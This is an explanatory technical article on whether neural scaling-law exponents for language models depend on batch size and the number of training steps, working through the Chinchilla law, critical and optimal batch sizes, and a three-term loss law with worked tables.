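# Do neural scaling-law exponents depend on batch size and the number of training steps?

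## What is a scaling-law exponent, and which training choices sit behind it?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to its number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the total arithmetic used in training. For language models the formula is usually a power law. Each time one of these quantities grows by a fixed factor, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by another fixed factor, which the exponent determines. Developers use such formulas to predict the error of a far larger training run from a series of small ones, and to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text.

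Researchers disagree about what determines the exponent. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) ties it to the geometry of the data. In its theory, the exponent is proportional to 1/d if the data lie on a d-dimensional surface. In the paper's experiments, changing the input data strongly affected the exponent, but merging image classes into broader ones did not. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of today's language models, so that data and architecture change only the level of the curve. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2026) argues that the model and data generally don't fix the exponent on their own, because it can also change with the training settings, which include batch size and the number of training steps.

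### Loss, steps and batches

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. An average loss of 2.5 nats per token over a long text means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8 percent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would result in a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

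Training repeats one operation many times. The computer takes a batch of M tokens and calculates the gradient, the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss on those tokens fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. That update is one training step, and in its simplest form it is

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η(k) · g(k)

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient averaged over the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. A batch is only a sample of the text, so g is a noisy estimate of the true gradient. A larger M averages away more of the noise. K, the number of steps, sets how many moves the run makes.

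The learning rate usually follows a schedule. In their standard runs, Kaplan and colleagues raised it linearly during a 3,000-step warmup, then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. Those runs lasted 250,000 steps, with about 524,000 tokens per batch.

The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into an update. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the formula above unchanged. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, and also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Muon, a newer method, treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the strength of the update across the matrix's directions.

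### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, including embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. The law is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model built to test the paper's conclusions.

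E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and which no model can remove. A/N^α is the extra loss that a perfectly trained model has because it is limited to N parameters. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. In both terms, the exponent (α or β) sets how fast the term shrinks as N or D grows, and the coefficient (A or B) sets its level. Doubling B doubles the data term at every D but doesn't change its slope on a log-log plot.

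*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refits the law to data reconstructed from the original charts and gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these values to three models, each with 20 training tokens per parameter. Compute follows the usual approximation C = 6ND floating-point operations.

| N | D | C | A/N^α | B/D^β | Reducible loss | Total loss |
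|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.713 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 0.314 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.138 | 1.955 |

Compute grows a hundredfold from the first row to the second. The reducible loss, which is total loss minus the floor, falls from 0.713 to 0.314, a slope of −0.178 on log-log axes. Total loss falls only from 2.530 to 2.131, a slope of −0.037. Over the next hundredfold increase in compute, the slope of reducible loss stays at −0.178, while the slope of total loss halves to −0.019. Extending a straight line through the first two total losses would predict 1.79 nats for the largest model, which is below the floor.

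So the slope measured from total loss is not constant if the floor is above zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore equates slope and exponent only for the loss in excess of the floor. It treats the law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports fits with and without a floor to six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the model-size exponent by nearly a factor of two.

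### Five quantities called "the exponent"

Papers use "exponent" for at least five different quantities, including the model-size, data and compute exponents. The model-size exponent is the power with which loss falls as model size N grows, when data are ample. The data exponent is the power with which loss falls as dataset size D grows, when the model is large enough not to be the constraint. The compute exponent describes how the lowest loss achievable with a compute budget C falls as C grows.

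The compute exponent follows from α and β. For a given compute budget C = 6ND, A/N^α + B/D^β is smallest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the refitted constants, αβ/(α+β) is 0.178, the slope in the table above.

The best model size grows as compute raised to the power a = β/(α+β), called the allocation exponent. This exponent describes how to spend a compute budget, but it doesn't determine how fast loss falls. For example, a is one half whether α and β are both 0.1 or both 0.5, but the compute exponent is 0.05 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) collects published values of a, which range from 0.45 to 0.73 for language models.

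Last comes the time exponent, the power with which loss falls as steps accumulate inside a single run.

| Exponent | Kaplan and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | Liu and Gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.076 | 0.348 | 1/3 |
| Data | 0.095 | 0.366 | 1/3 |
| Compute | 0.057 at fixed batch size, 0.050 after adjustment | 0.178 | 1/6 |
| Allocation | 0.73 | 0.513 | 1/2 |
| Time | 0.76 | none | 1/3 |

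The columns measure slightly different things. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor and left embeddings out of N. Omitting the floor can by itself produce a gap as wide as the one between 0.076 and 0.348, because with unlimited data, the total loss in the refitted law has a local slope of 0.106 at 100 million parameters and 0.057 at a billion. Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent comes from runs that reused a limited dataset until the test loss stopped falling, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one pass through their data. The two time exponents also use different measures of time. Kaplan and colleagues converted steps into the number that a very large batch would have needed, and Liu and Gore replace steps with the running sum of the learning rate.

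The Kaplan column gives two compute exponents that differ in how they account for batch size. The first, 0.057, comes from runs that all used the same batch size. Kaplan et al. then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch, which wastes fewer tokens, and the exponent became 0.050. Over a millionfold increase in compute, loss would fall to 46 percent of its starting value with an exponent of 0.057 and to 50 percent with 0.050. They recommended the adjusted exponent for predictions.

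### What a law in N and D leaves out

When a run does not repeat its data, the token budget is the product of batch size and steps:

D = M × K

The Chinchilla law contains D but neither M nor K. A billion-parameter model can train on 20 billion tokens in about 38,000 steps of 524,288 tokens or about 305,000 steps of 65,536 tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 2.53 nats for both. It gives the same loss for a single step on one batch of 20 billion tokens, which would leave the model close to its random starting point. The formula can therefore hold only if M and K grow together by some sensible rule, and the fitted β is the slope under that rule. A different rule might or might not have given the same β.

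Rules for setting batch size differ a good deal in practice. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, kept 65,536 tokens in every batch for models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They increased the token budget only by adding steps, from roughly 57,000 for a model of 186 million parameters to 800,000 for the largest. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with a batch that doubled from 1.5 to 3 million tokens midway. Hoffmann and colleagues mention only "well-tested heuristics" for choosing batch sizes in general. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that they did not study how this choice affected the fit. In the published rules that Schaipp compares, the best batch size grows with the number of training tokens, D, at rates from D^0.38 to D^0.69.

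Theories of the exponent also make assumptions about batch size and learning rate. Bahri and colleagues derive an exponent of exactly 1 for one regime of data scaling, and expect it to hold for training in batches if the batch size stays fixed as the dataset grows. Liu and Gore treat the time exponent as fundamental and infer the data exponent from it. Their inference requires the amount of data, D, to grow in proportion to training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. This proportionality is exact when every run uses the same batch size and learning rate. They argue that it is otherwise close to exact with careful tuning, but concede that D can grow somewhat faster than training time.

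### Three claims to test

"The exponent depends on batch size" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The fixed-batch claim is that different constant batch sizes give different exponents. To test it, an experimenter trains a series of models on increasing token budgets with, say, 250,000 tokens per batch, repeats the series with 2 million, and compares the two fitted exponents.

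The tuned envelope is the curve of the lowest loss reachable at each budget when the experimenter picks the best batch size and learning rate for every budget separately. The envelope claim is that the slope of this curve still depends on the rest of the recipe, such as the optimizer, the shape of the schedule or a cap on the number of steps.

The coefficient claim is that changing the training recipe multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor at every compute budget. The loss curves are then parallel on logarithmic axes, and a better recipe has the same effect as multiplying compute by a constant. That constant can be large. With a compute exponent of 0.178, cutting the coefficient by 10 percent reduces the reducible loss as much as using 1.8 times the compute.

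The fixed-batch claim can be true while the envelope claim is false. If the best batch size grows with the token budget, a constant batch size gets further from the best one as the budget increases, so its curve bends away from the envelope even when the envelope's slope stays the same. The coefficient claim contradicts either of the other two only when both claims are about the same set of runs. A paper that reports parallel curves from tuned runs therefore does not refute one that reports diverging curves at fixed batch sizes.

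Distinguishing a change in slope from a change in level requires precise measurement. Suppose two recipes reach the same loss at 20 billion tokens, with data exponents of 0.366 and 0.340. The difference between the exponents is slightly more than the standard error of 0.02 that Besiroglu and colleagues report for β. At 2 trillion tokens, the data terms would differ by 13 percent, but the total losses would differ by only 0.008 nats. That is less than the variation of roughly 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues report between runs that differ only in random seed.

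## Why does batch size change what a token or a training step is worth?

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but with diminishing returns, so the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss depends on batch size. If the strength of this dependence differs between small and large runs, it changes the fitted exponent as well as the level of the curve.

### Gradient noise

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated how much a single step can gain. Let G be the true gradient, and let Σ be the covariance of the gradients from single examples, which measures how widely they scatter around G. Averaging over a batch divides this scatter by M. After a step with learning rate η, the expected loss is approximately

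L − η|G|² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/M)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss surface curves, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term η|G|² is the gain from moving downhill. The term with GᵀHG is the cost of overshooting on a curved surface, and the term with tr(HΣ)/M is the cost of the random part of the move. Only this last cost depends on batch size. With the best η for each M, the expected improvement is

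ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + M_noise/M), where M_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

A batch one tenth the size of the gradient noise scale, M_noise, achieves 9 percent of ΔL_max, the improvement per step from a noiseless gradient. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50 percent, and one ten times larger achieves 91 percent. So doubling a small batch nearly doubles the progress per step, while doubling a very large one uses twice as many tokens for little extra progress.

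The noise scale usually rises during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the loss approaches a minimum while the scatter stays roughly the same. The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 partway through a run, the noise scale rose by the same factor.

### The cost of reaching a target loss

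The trade-off for a whole run follows from adding up single steps. Suppose that a run with noiseless gradients would reach a target loss in K_min steps. With batches of M tokens, the progress of each noiseless step takes 1 + M_noise/M ordinary steps, which use M + M_noise tokens. Summed over the run, this gives

K = K_min + D_min/M

D = D_min + M × K_min

where D_min is the sum of the noise scales over the K_min noiseless steps. The noise scale can change during the run without affecting this result, as long as M stays constant. Dividing the first equation by K_min and the second by D_min gives K/K_min − 1 = D_min/(M × K_min) and D/D_min − 1 = M × K_min/D_min. The right-hand sides are reciprocals, so

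(K/K_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1

K_min is the fewest steps in which training can reach the target, which requires very large batches. D_min is the fewest tokens needed to reach it, which requires very small batches. The critical batch size is M_crit = D_min/K_min, and training with batch size M needs D = D_min(1 + M/M_crit) tokens to reach the target.

For example, if reaching a target loss takes at least 10,000 steps (K_min) and at least 10 billion tokens (D_min), the critical batch size is D_min/K_min = 1 million tokens.

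| Batch size M | Steps K | Tokens D |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 200,000 | 60,000 | 12 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |
| 20 million | 10,500 | 210 billion |

Doubling the batch size from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens nearly halves the number of training steps and increases the total tokens used by 9 percent. Doubling it from 10 million to 20 million reduces the number of steps by only 5 percent and increases the total tokens by 91 percent. At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

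McCandlish and colleagues concede that the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", such as optimizing one step at a time and ignoring effects that only appear over many steps. But they tested it on image classifiers, image generators, a language model and game-playing agents, searching for the best learning rate at each batch size. The formula matched most of the measured trade-offs well, and the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. For the language model, an LSTM (an older type of network than the transformer), the critical batch size was about 700 tokens early in training and about 100,000 for the full run. LSTMs of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss.

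In this model, batch size can change the level or the slope of a scaling curve. If every run uses its own critical batch size, each needs 2 × D_min tokens. This raises the coefficient of the data term by a factor of 2^β, about 1.29 with the refitted Chinchilla β of 0.366, and leaves the exponent unchanged. If every run uses the same batch size M while the critical batch size grows, the share of wasted tokens is large in small runs and close to zero in large ones, so the slope changes too.

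### How Kaplan and colleagues corrected their runs

Kaplan and colleagues ran into the latter problem, because most of their models trained with the same 524,288 tokens per batch. They hadn't used the critical batch size from the start because it depends on the loss a run is going to reach. To correct for this, they measured the trade-off for two transformer sizes and fitted the critical batch size as a power of the loss alone:

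M_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/0.21) tokens

The critical batch size, M_crit, roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13 percent. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" replaced the compute C of each run, trained at batch size M, with C/(1 + M/M_crit), the estimated compute for reaching the same loss with a very small batch. The table applies the paper's formula to four values of the loss.

| Loss (nats) | Critical batch size | Compute remaining after correction |
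|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 94,000 | 15% |
| 4.0 | 272,000 | 34% |
| 3.0 | 1.07 million | 67% |
| 2.5 | 2.55 million | 83% |

The correction removes most of the compute from the weakest runs and little from the strongest, so the same improvement in loss spans a wider range of compute and the slope becomes shallower. With the uncorrected exponent of 0.057, halving the loss from 5 to 2.5 takes about 190,000 times as much compute. With the corrected exponent of 0.050, it takes about 1.04 million times as much, which is 5.5 times the uncorrected ratio.

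They also derived the compute exponent from their other fits:

1/(1/α_S + 1/α_B + 1/α_N)

Here α_N = 0.076 is the model-size exponent, α_S = 0.76 is the time exponent, and α_B = 0.21 is the exponent in the formula for the critical batch size. With these values the formula gives 0.052, although Kaplan and colleagues print 0.054 in one place and 0.052 in another. The formula contains a sum because the model-size, batch-size and step requirements multiply. To cut the loss by 10 percent, the model has to grow by a factor of 4.0, the critical batch size by 1.65, and the minimum number of steps by 1.15, which together require 7.6 times the compute.

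The batch exponent α_B enters this formula because the minimum number of tokens is M_crit × K_min, and gradient noise, not the experimenter's choice, makes M_crit grow as the loss falls. If every run used the same batch size M, far above critical, the number of tokens would be M × K_min, so the 1/α_B term would drop out and the exponent would be 0.069. The fixed-batch exponent of 0.057 lies between 0.052 and 0.069, as expected for a series in which the weaker runs train above the critical batch size and the stronger ones below it, with the crossover at a loss of about 3.5 nats.

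This is evidence for the fixed-batch claim, but only over a limited range. As the loss keeps falling, M/M_crit goes to zero and the correction disappears, so the fixed-batch curve should approach the slope of the corrected one. The two fitted power laws therefore can't both hold indefinitely. Kaplan and colleagues were "not especially confident" in their critical batch sizes at losses far outside the range they had measured.

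### Critical batch size follows the data

Kaplan and colleagues' formula depends only on the loss, so it gives the same critical batch size for a small model trained on many tokens and a large model trained on few if both reach the same loss. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of model size and data separately in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They increased model size at a constant 3.07 billion tokens, then increased the tokens for a 302-million-parameter model, then increased both together. The critical batch size barely changed with model size but grew with the number of training tokens, D, roughly as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. Their definition is stricter than the one from 2018 because it allows only 20 percent more tokens than the minimum, instead of 100 percent.

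Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found nearly the same exponent with a different method. They trained about 400 models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, most with 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues had kept the learning rate constant, averaged the weights and used no weight decay (the shrinking of parameters at every step). Bergsma and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly to zero and tuned the weight decay for most combinations of model, data and batch size. Their critical batch size grows as D_min^0.462, or with an exponent of about 0.5 when the fit includes their largest runs. They also explain why critical batch size had seemed to follow a power of the loss. It does for models with the same number of tokens per parameter, because their loss is approximately a power of the data, but models with different ratios fall on separate lines.

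Two of their 3.3-billion-parameter runs show the trade-off. One used 4.1 million tokens per batch and reached a loss of 2.1688 after 76.5 billion tokens. The other used twice the batch size and reached 2.1695 after 99.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size therefore took about 35 percent fewer steps but 30 percent more tokens, which implies a critical batch size of about 9.4 million tokens.

To find how many tokens each batch size needs to reach a given loss, Bergsma and colleagues fitted a separate law, L = E + B/D^β, to each batch size, with its own floor E, coefficient B and exponent β. These fits could test the fixed-batch claim, but the paper plots the curves without listing the exponents, so it doesn't directly show whether β differs between batch sizes. Some fits may use only three token budgets, and Bergsma and colleagues trust them only between the measured points. They expect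 all the curves to converge as D grows. If so, the curves for oversized batches start higher and fall faster, so their local slopes differ from the others even though they all end up at the same losses.

The critical-batch law can be used to estimate how much a fixed batch size changes the fitted exponent. Suppose the loss follows D_min^(−0.366), where D_min is the minimum number of tokens needed to reach that loss, and every run uses 2 million tokens per batch. By Bergsma and colleagues' fit, the critical batch size is 1.4 million tokens when D_min is 1 billion, 11.7 million when it is 100 billion, and 98 million when it is 10 trillion. The runs then need 2.44, 1.17 and 1.02 times the minimum number of tokens. Fitting a power law to the tokens actually used gives an exponent of about 0.435 for D_min between 1 billion and 100 billion, which is 19 percent too steep. Between 100 billion and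 10 trillion, the fitted exponent is 0.377, which is 3 percent too steep.

Some researchers now avoid this distortion by increasing the batch size with the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes Zhang and colleagues' critical batch size, subtracts 20 percent as a safety margin and rounds down to a power of two. The batch size then grows from about 262,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens to about 2.1 million for a run of 152 billion.

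These laws give one critical batch size for a whole run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) instead measures a local value at successive points in the training of OLMo, a family of open language models, and finds that it rises. An attempted derivation of the whole-run law from these measurements, in the paper's appendix, assumes that the best constant batch size minimizes the squared distance to the local values, which makes it their average. If the local value grows as a power of the number of steps, the average grows as the same power of the run's length. The 2018 derivation also gives an average, since D_min/K_min is the mean noise scale over the noiseless steps. Changing the batch size during a run could in theory save tokens or steps, but McCandlish and colleagues predicted a gain of only about 4 percent for one image classifier.

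### Why the smallest batch isn't the best one

Experiments with AdamW contradict an implausible consequence of the equation D = D_min(1 + M/M_crit), which implies that the best batch size for a fixed token budget is a single token, because every reduction in the batch size M lowers the number of tokens needed. In one such experiment, Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12.1 billion tokens at eight batch sizes, tuning the weight decay for each.

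| Batch size M (tokens) | Steps K | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | 93,800 | 2.579 |
| 258,000 | 46,900 | 2.565 |
| 516,000 | 23,400 | 2.563 |
| 1.03 million | 11,700 | 2.570 |
| 2.06 million | 5,900 | 2.592 |
| 4.13 million | 2,900 | 2.637 |
| 8.26 million | 1,500 | 2.733 |
| 16.5 million | 730 | 2.891 |

The loss is lowest at about half a million tokens per batch. It is 0.016 nats lower there than at the smallest batch size, a difference several times the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was below 0.003 for the 111-million-parameter model. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns training efficiency, from the optimal batch size, which concerns the final loss.

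Nobody has fully explained the optimum. One possible explanation is incomplete tuning, in which case the penalty for small batches would shrink or vanish if the experimenter tuned everything. With the default learning rate and weight decay, the gap between the smallest and the best batch in this experiment was 0.032 nats, and tuning the weight decay halved it. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that Adam's averaging parameters also need adjusting for very small batches. Adam averages over a set number of steps, so the number of tokens it averages over depends on the batch size. With the setting used here, the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 20 steps, which contain 2.6 million tokens at the smallest batch size in the table and 330 million at the largest. McCandlish and colleagues had already noticed small-batch deviations in some Atari games and suggested that small batches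 were more sensitive to settings such as momentum.

Another possibility is that the formula itself is wrong for optimizers that normalize their updates, as AdamW does. Schaipp points to theoretical bounds for a related class of methods in which the error has one term that falls with M and another that falls with K. More steps then can't fully compensate for a tiny batch, even with the best learning rate. His three-term law has the same structure. Von Rütte and colleagues (2026), whose proposal Schaipp describes, modified the 2018 equation instead:

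((K/K_min)^a − 1)((M/M_min)^a − 1) = 1

In this equation, a is a fitted constant, not the allocation exponent. A batch-size factor replaces the token factor, so a batch size at or below M_min can't reach the target loss, however many steps the run takes. The number of tokens, M × K, is smallest when both powers equal 2, so the optimal batch size is 2^(1/a) times M_min.

If small batches do worse only because they are poorly tuned, the interior optimum in batch size comes from the usual training recipe and disappears with proper tuning. If normalized updates cause the optimum, it remains after tuning, and computing the tuned envelope requires finding the best batch size again as the token budget grows.

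### How fast the optimal batch size grows

In the largest public test, *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 processors. Schaipp reanalysed about 3,000 of these runs, all of dense transformers, and kept only the best learning rate for each of the 246 combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps. These models have 60 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and the token budgets used for the scaling fits range from 2 to 100 billion. The learning rates span a factor of about 11, and the batch sizes range from 32,768 to about 4.2 million tokens.

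For each model size and token budget D, Li and colleagues found the combination of learning rate and batch size with the lowest smoothed training loss, then fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the best values. Their fit, which they call Step Law, gives an optimal batch size of 0.58 × D^0.571 tokens, largely independent of model size. To test it, they ran 120 combinations of settings on a case left out of the fit, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Step Law's predicted settings gave a loss within 0.09 percent of the lowest they found.

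Bergsma and colleagues found slower growth, as D^0.383. DeepSeek fitted both batch size and the best token budget to compute, as C^0.327 and C^0.475. Schaipp divides the first exponent by the second, which gives a batch size that grows as D^0.688. The next table shows the batch sizes that the three rules give.

| Token budget D | 0.58 × D^0.571 (Step Law) | 62.7 × D^0.383 | 0.086 × D^0.688 |
|---|---|---|---|
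| 10 billion | 0.30 million | 0.42 million | 0.65 million |
| 100 billion | 1.1 million | 1.0 million | 3.2 million |
| 1 trillion | 4.1 million | 2.5 million | 15.5 million |
| 10 trillion | 15.4 million | 6.0 million | 75.6 million |

At 100 billion tokens, Step Law and Bergsma and colleagues' rule recommend batch sizes within 10 percent of each other. At 10 trillion tokens, Step Law's batch size is 2.6 times that of Bergsma and colleagues' rule, and the batch size from the rule derived from DeepSeek is nearly 13 times as large. Training on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 650,000 steps under Step Law, 1.7 million under Bergsma and colleagues' rule and 130,000 under the rule derived from DeepSeek.

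Part of the disagreement probably arises because the optimal batch size is hard to locate, since the loss changes very little around it. Schaipp estimates that the batch size can vary about fourfold while wasting no more than 5 percent of compute. When he repeated the direct fit on Li and colleagues' data, he got an exponent of 0.584, but leaving out the largest token budget for each model size reduced it to 0.468. That drop is more than half the difference between the exponents in Step Law and in Bergsma and colleagues' rule.

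The recipes also differ. Li and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1 and describe a warmup of 2,000 steps, while Bergsma and colleagues tuned the weight decay and used 10 percent of each run for warmup. A fixed warmup penalizes large batches when the token budget is small. Two billion tokens in batches of about a million make only 1,900 steps, so the learning rate would never reach its peak. This may have lowered the measured optimal batch size at small budgets and made Step Law steeper. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), which recalibrates the law for models below 59 million parameters, likewise treats comparisons with the law as meaningless unless the optimizer and schedule are fixed.

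Sensitivity to batch size also varies between recipes. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens with the learning rate retuned at each batch size. The best loss varied by only 0.001 nats between 256,000 and 1 million tokens per batch, and 2 million was within 0.004. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiment, with a similar token budget, using 2 million tokens per batch raised the loss by 0.029 nats. The hypersphere paper's later experiments all used 2 million tokens per batch so that batch size would not confound the scaling results. But the paper tested batch size at only one token budget, and the critical batch size may well be lower for smaller budgets.

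If the optimal batch size grows with data, the predicted error in the slope of a fixed-batch series also changes. In the 2018 model, a constant batch size wastes fewer tokens as the budget grows, so the measured slope is too steep and gradually approaches the correct one. With an interior optimum, this holds only until the optimal batch size reaches the constant one. For 2 million tokens per batch, that happens at about 280 billion tokens under Step Law and 580 billion under Bergsma and colleagues' rule. Beyond that point the batch is too small, the gap between the loss and the envelope widens again, and the measured slope is too shallow. The same batch size can therefore yield an exponent above or below the envelope's, depending on the token budgets in the series.

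## What exponent appears when batch size and step count grow by different rules?

Working out how a batch-size rule changes the exponent requires a loss formula with separate terms for batch size and steps. Schaipp proposed one in July 2026. His three-term law keeps the floor and the model-size term of the Chinchilla law but splits the data term in two:

L = E + A/N^α + P/M^μ + Q/K^κ

The batch term P/M^μ is the part of the loss that more steps cannot reduce at batch size M, and the step term Q/K^κ is the part that larger batches cannot reduce after K steps. Schaipp fitted the law to Li and colleagues' runs and obtained A = 12.6, α = 0.132, P = 4.9, μ = 0.139, Q = 4.27 and κ = 0.182, with a floor E of practically zero.

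A scaling path is the rule by which the batch size M and the number of steps K grow with the token budget D. If M grows as D^p, then K must grow as D^(1−p), because their product is D. Only the number of steps grows when p = 0, and only the batch size grows when p = 1.

### The exponent on the tuned path

For a given token budget, K = D/M, so the two data terms are

P/M^μ + Q × M^κ/D^κ

The first falls as M grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where the derivative with respect to M is zero, which happens when μP/M^μ = κQ/K^κ. Solving for M gives the optimal batch size:

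M* = (μP/κQ)^(1/(μ+κ)) × D^(κ/(μ+κ))

The best number of steps, D/M*, grows as D^(μ/(μ+κ)). Putting both back into the law makes the batch term and the step term shrink at the same rate, D^(−τ), where

τ = μκ/(μ+κ)

With Schaipp's constants, M* is 0.66 × D^0.567, close to Step Law's 0.58 × D^0.571. At 100 billion tokens, the three-term law gives a batch of 1.14 million tokens and about 87,000 steps. The tuned exponent τ is 0.079.

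τ is always smaller than both μ and κ, because 1/τ = 1/μ + 1/κ. Halving the batch term takes a batch 146 times as large, and halving the step term takes 45 times as many steps. Halving both takes the product, about 6,600 times as many tokens.

The law also reproduces the shape of the trade-off between batch size and steps. Let M_min be the batch size at which the batch term alone uses up the loss allowed by a target, and K_min the corresponding number of steps. The three-term law then becomes

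((M/M_min)^μ − 1)((K/K_min)^κ − 1) = 1

In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), von Rütte and colleagues modified the 2018 equation in the same way, but with one exponent instead of two. They found that it accurately described runs with equal loss for models that learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. However, the optimal batch size grew as D^0.82, while a three-term law with μ = κ would give D^0.5. A good fit to equal-loss curves therefore doesn't establish how M_min and K_min change as the target loss falls, and the scaling exponent depends on that change.

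### Fixed batches, fixed steps and the paths between

At a fixed batch size the batch term is a constant, and the law becomes

L = (E + A/N^α + P/M^μ) + Q × M^κ/D^κ

Fitting a floor plus a power of D to a series with a fixed batch size gives the exponent κ and a floor that is too high by P/M^μ. With 1 million tokens per batch, the floor is 0.72 nats too high and the exponent is 0.182, which is 2.3 times the tuned exponent. The larger exponent makes additional data look more effective, even though no run in the series has a lower loss than a tuned run with the same number of tokens. If the number of steps is fixed instead, the fit gives the exponent μ and a floor that is too high by Q/K^κ, which is 0.53 nats at 100,000 steps.

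The ratio of the fixed-batch exponent to the tuned one is κ/τ = 1 + κ/μ, which equals 1/(1 − p*) if the optimal batch size grows as D^(p*). The faster the optimal batch size grows with D, the more a fixed-batch fit overestimates the tuned exponent.

On a path with M ∝ D^p, the batch term shrinks as D^(−μp) and the step term as D^(−κ(1−p)). The term that shrinks more slowly dominates once D is large enough, so the eventual exponent is the smaller of μp and κ(1−p). These exponents are equal only on the tuned path, where both are τ, and every other power-law path has a lower eventual exponent.

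The five paths in the table all start at the optimum for 100 billion tokens, where the two data terms add up to 1.243 nats. The free-floor exponent comes from fitting a constant plus a power of D to the data terms at 100 billion, 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens. The no-floor exponent comes from a straight line between the first and last of these points on log-log axes. Both calculations first subtract E and the model-size term from the loss.

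| Path | p | Data terms at 10 trillion tokens (nats) | Free-floor exponent | No-floor exponent | Eventual exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch size | 0 | 0.938 | 0.182 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Bergsma and colleagues' rule | 0.383 | 0.873 | 0.088 | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| Tuned | 0.567 | 0.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Rule derived from DeepSeek | 0.688 | 0.868 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| Fixed steps | 1 | 0.910 | 0.139 | 0.068 | 0 |

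When batch size and step count leave the tuned path, the fitted exponent rises if the fit includes a free floor and falls if it doesn't. Both columns use the same runs. Off the tuned path, one of the data terms shrinks too slowly, so the curve flattens as D grows. A fit with a free floor treats this flattening as part of the floor and fits a steep power law to the rest. A fit without one is a straight line on log-log axes, and the flattening lowers its slope.

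The exponent also depends on the range of training tokens. A batch of 1 million tokens is too large for runs shorter than about 79 billion tokens and too small for longer ones. Its no-floor exponent is 0.096 between 1 and 100 billion tokens, above the tuned 0.079, and 0.060 between 100 billion and 10 trillion. Over any given range of budgets, larger fixed batches give steeper no-floor slopes. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) measured a trend in the same direction for SignGD, an optimizer that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, with slopes rising from 0.06 at the smallest batch size to 0.33 at the largest.

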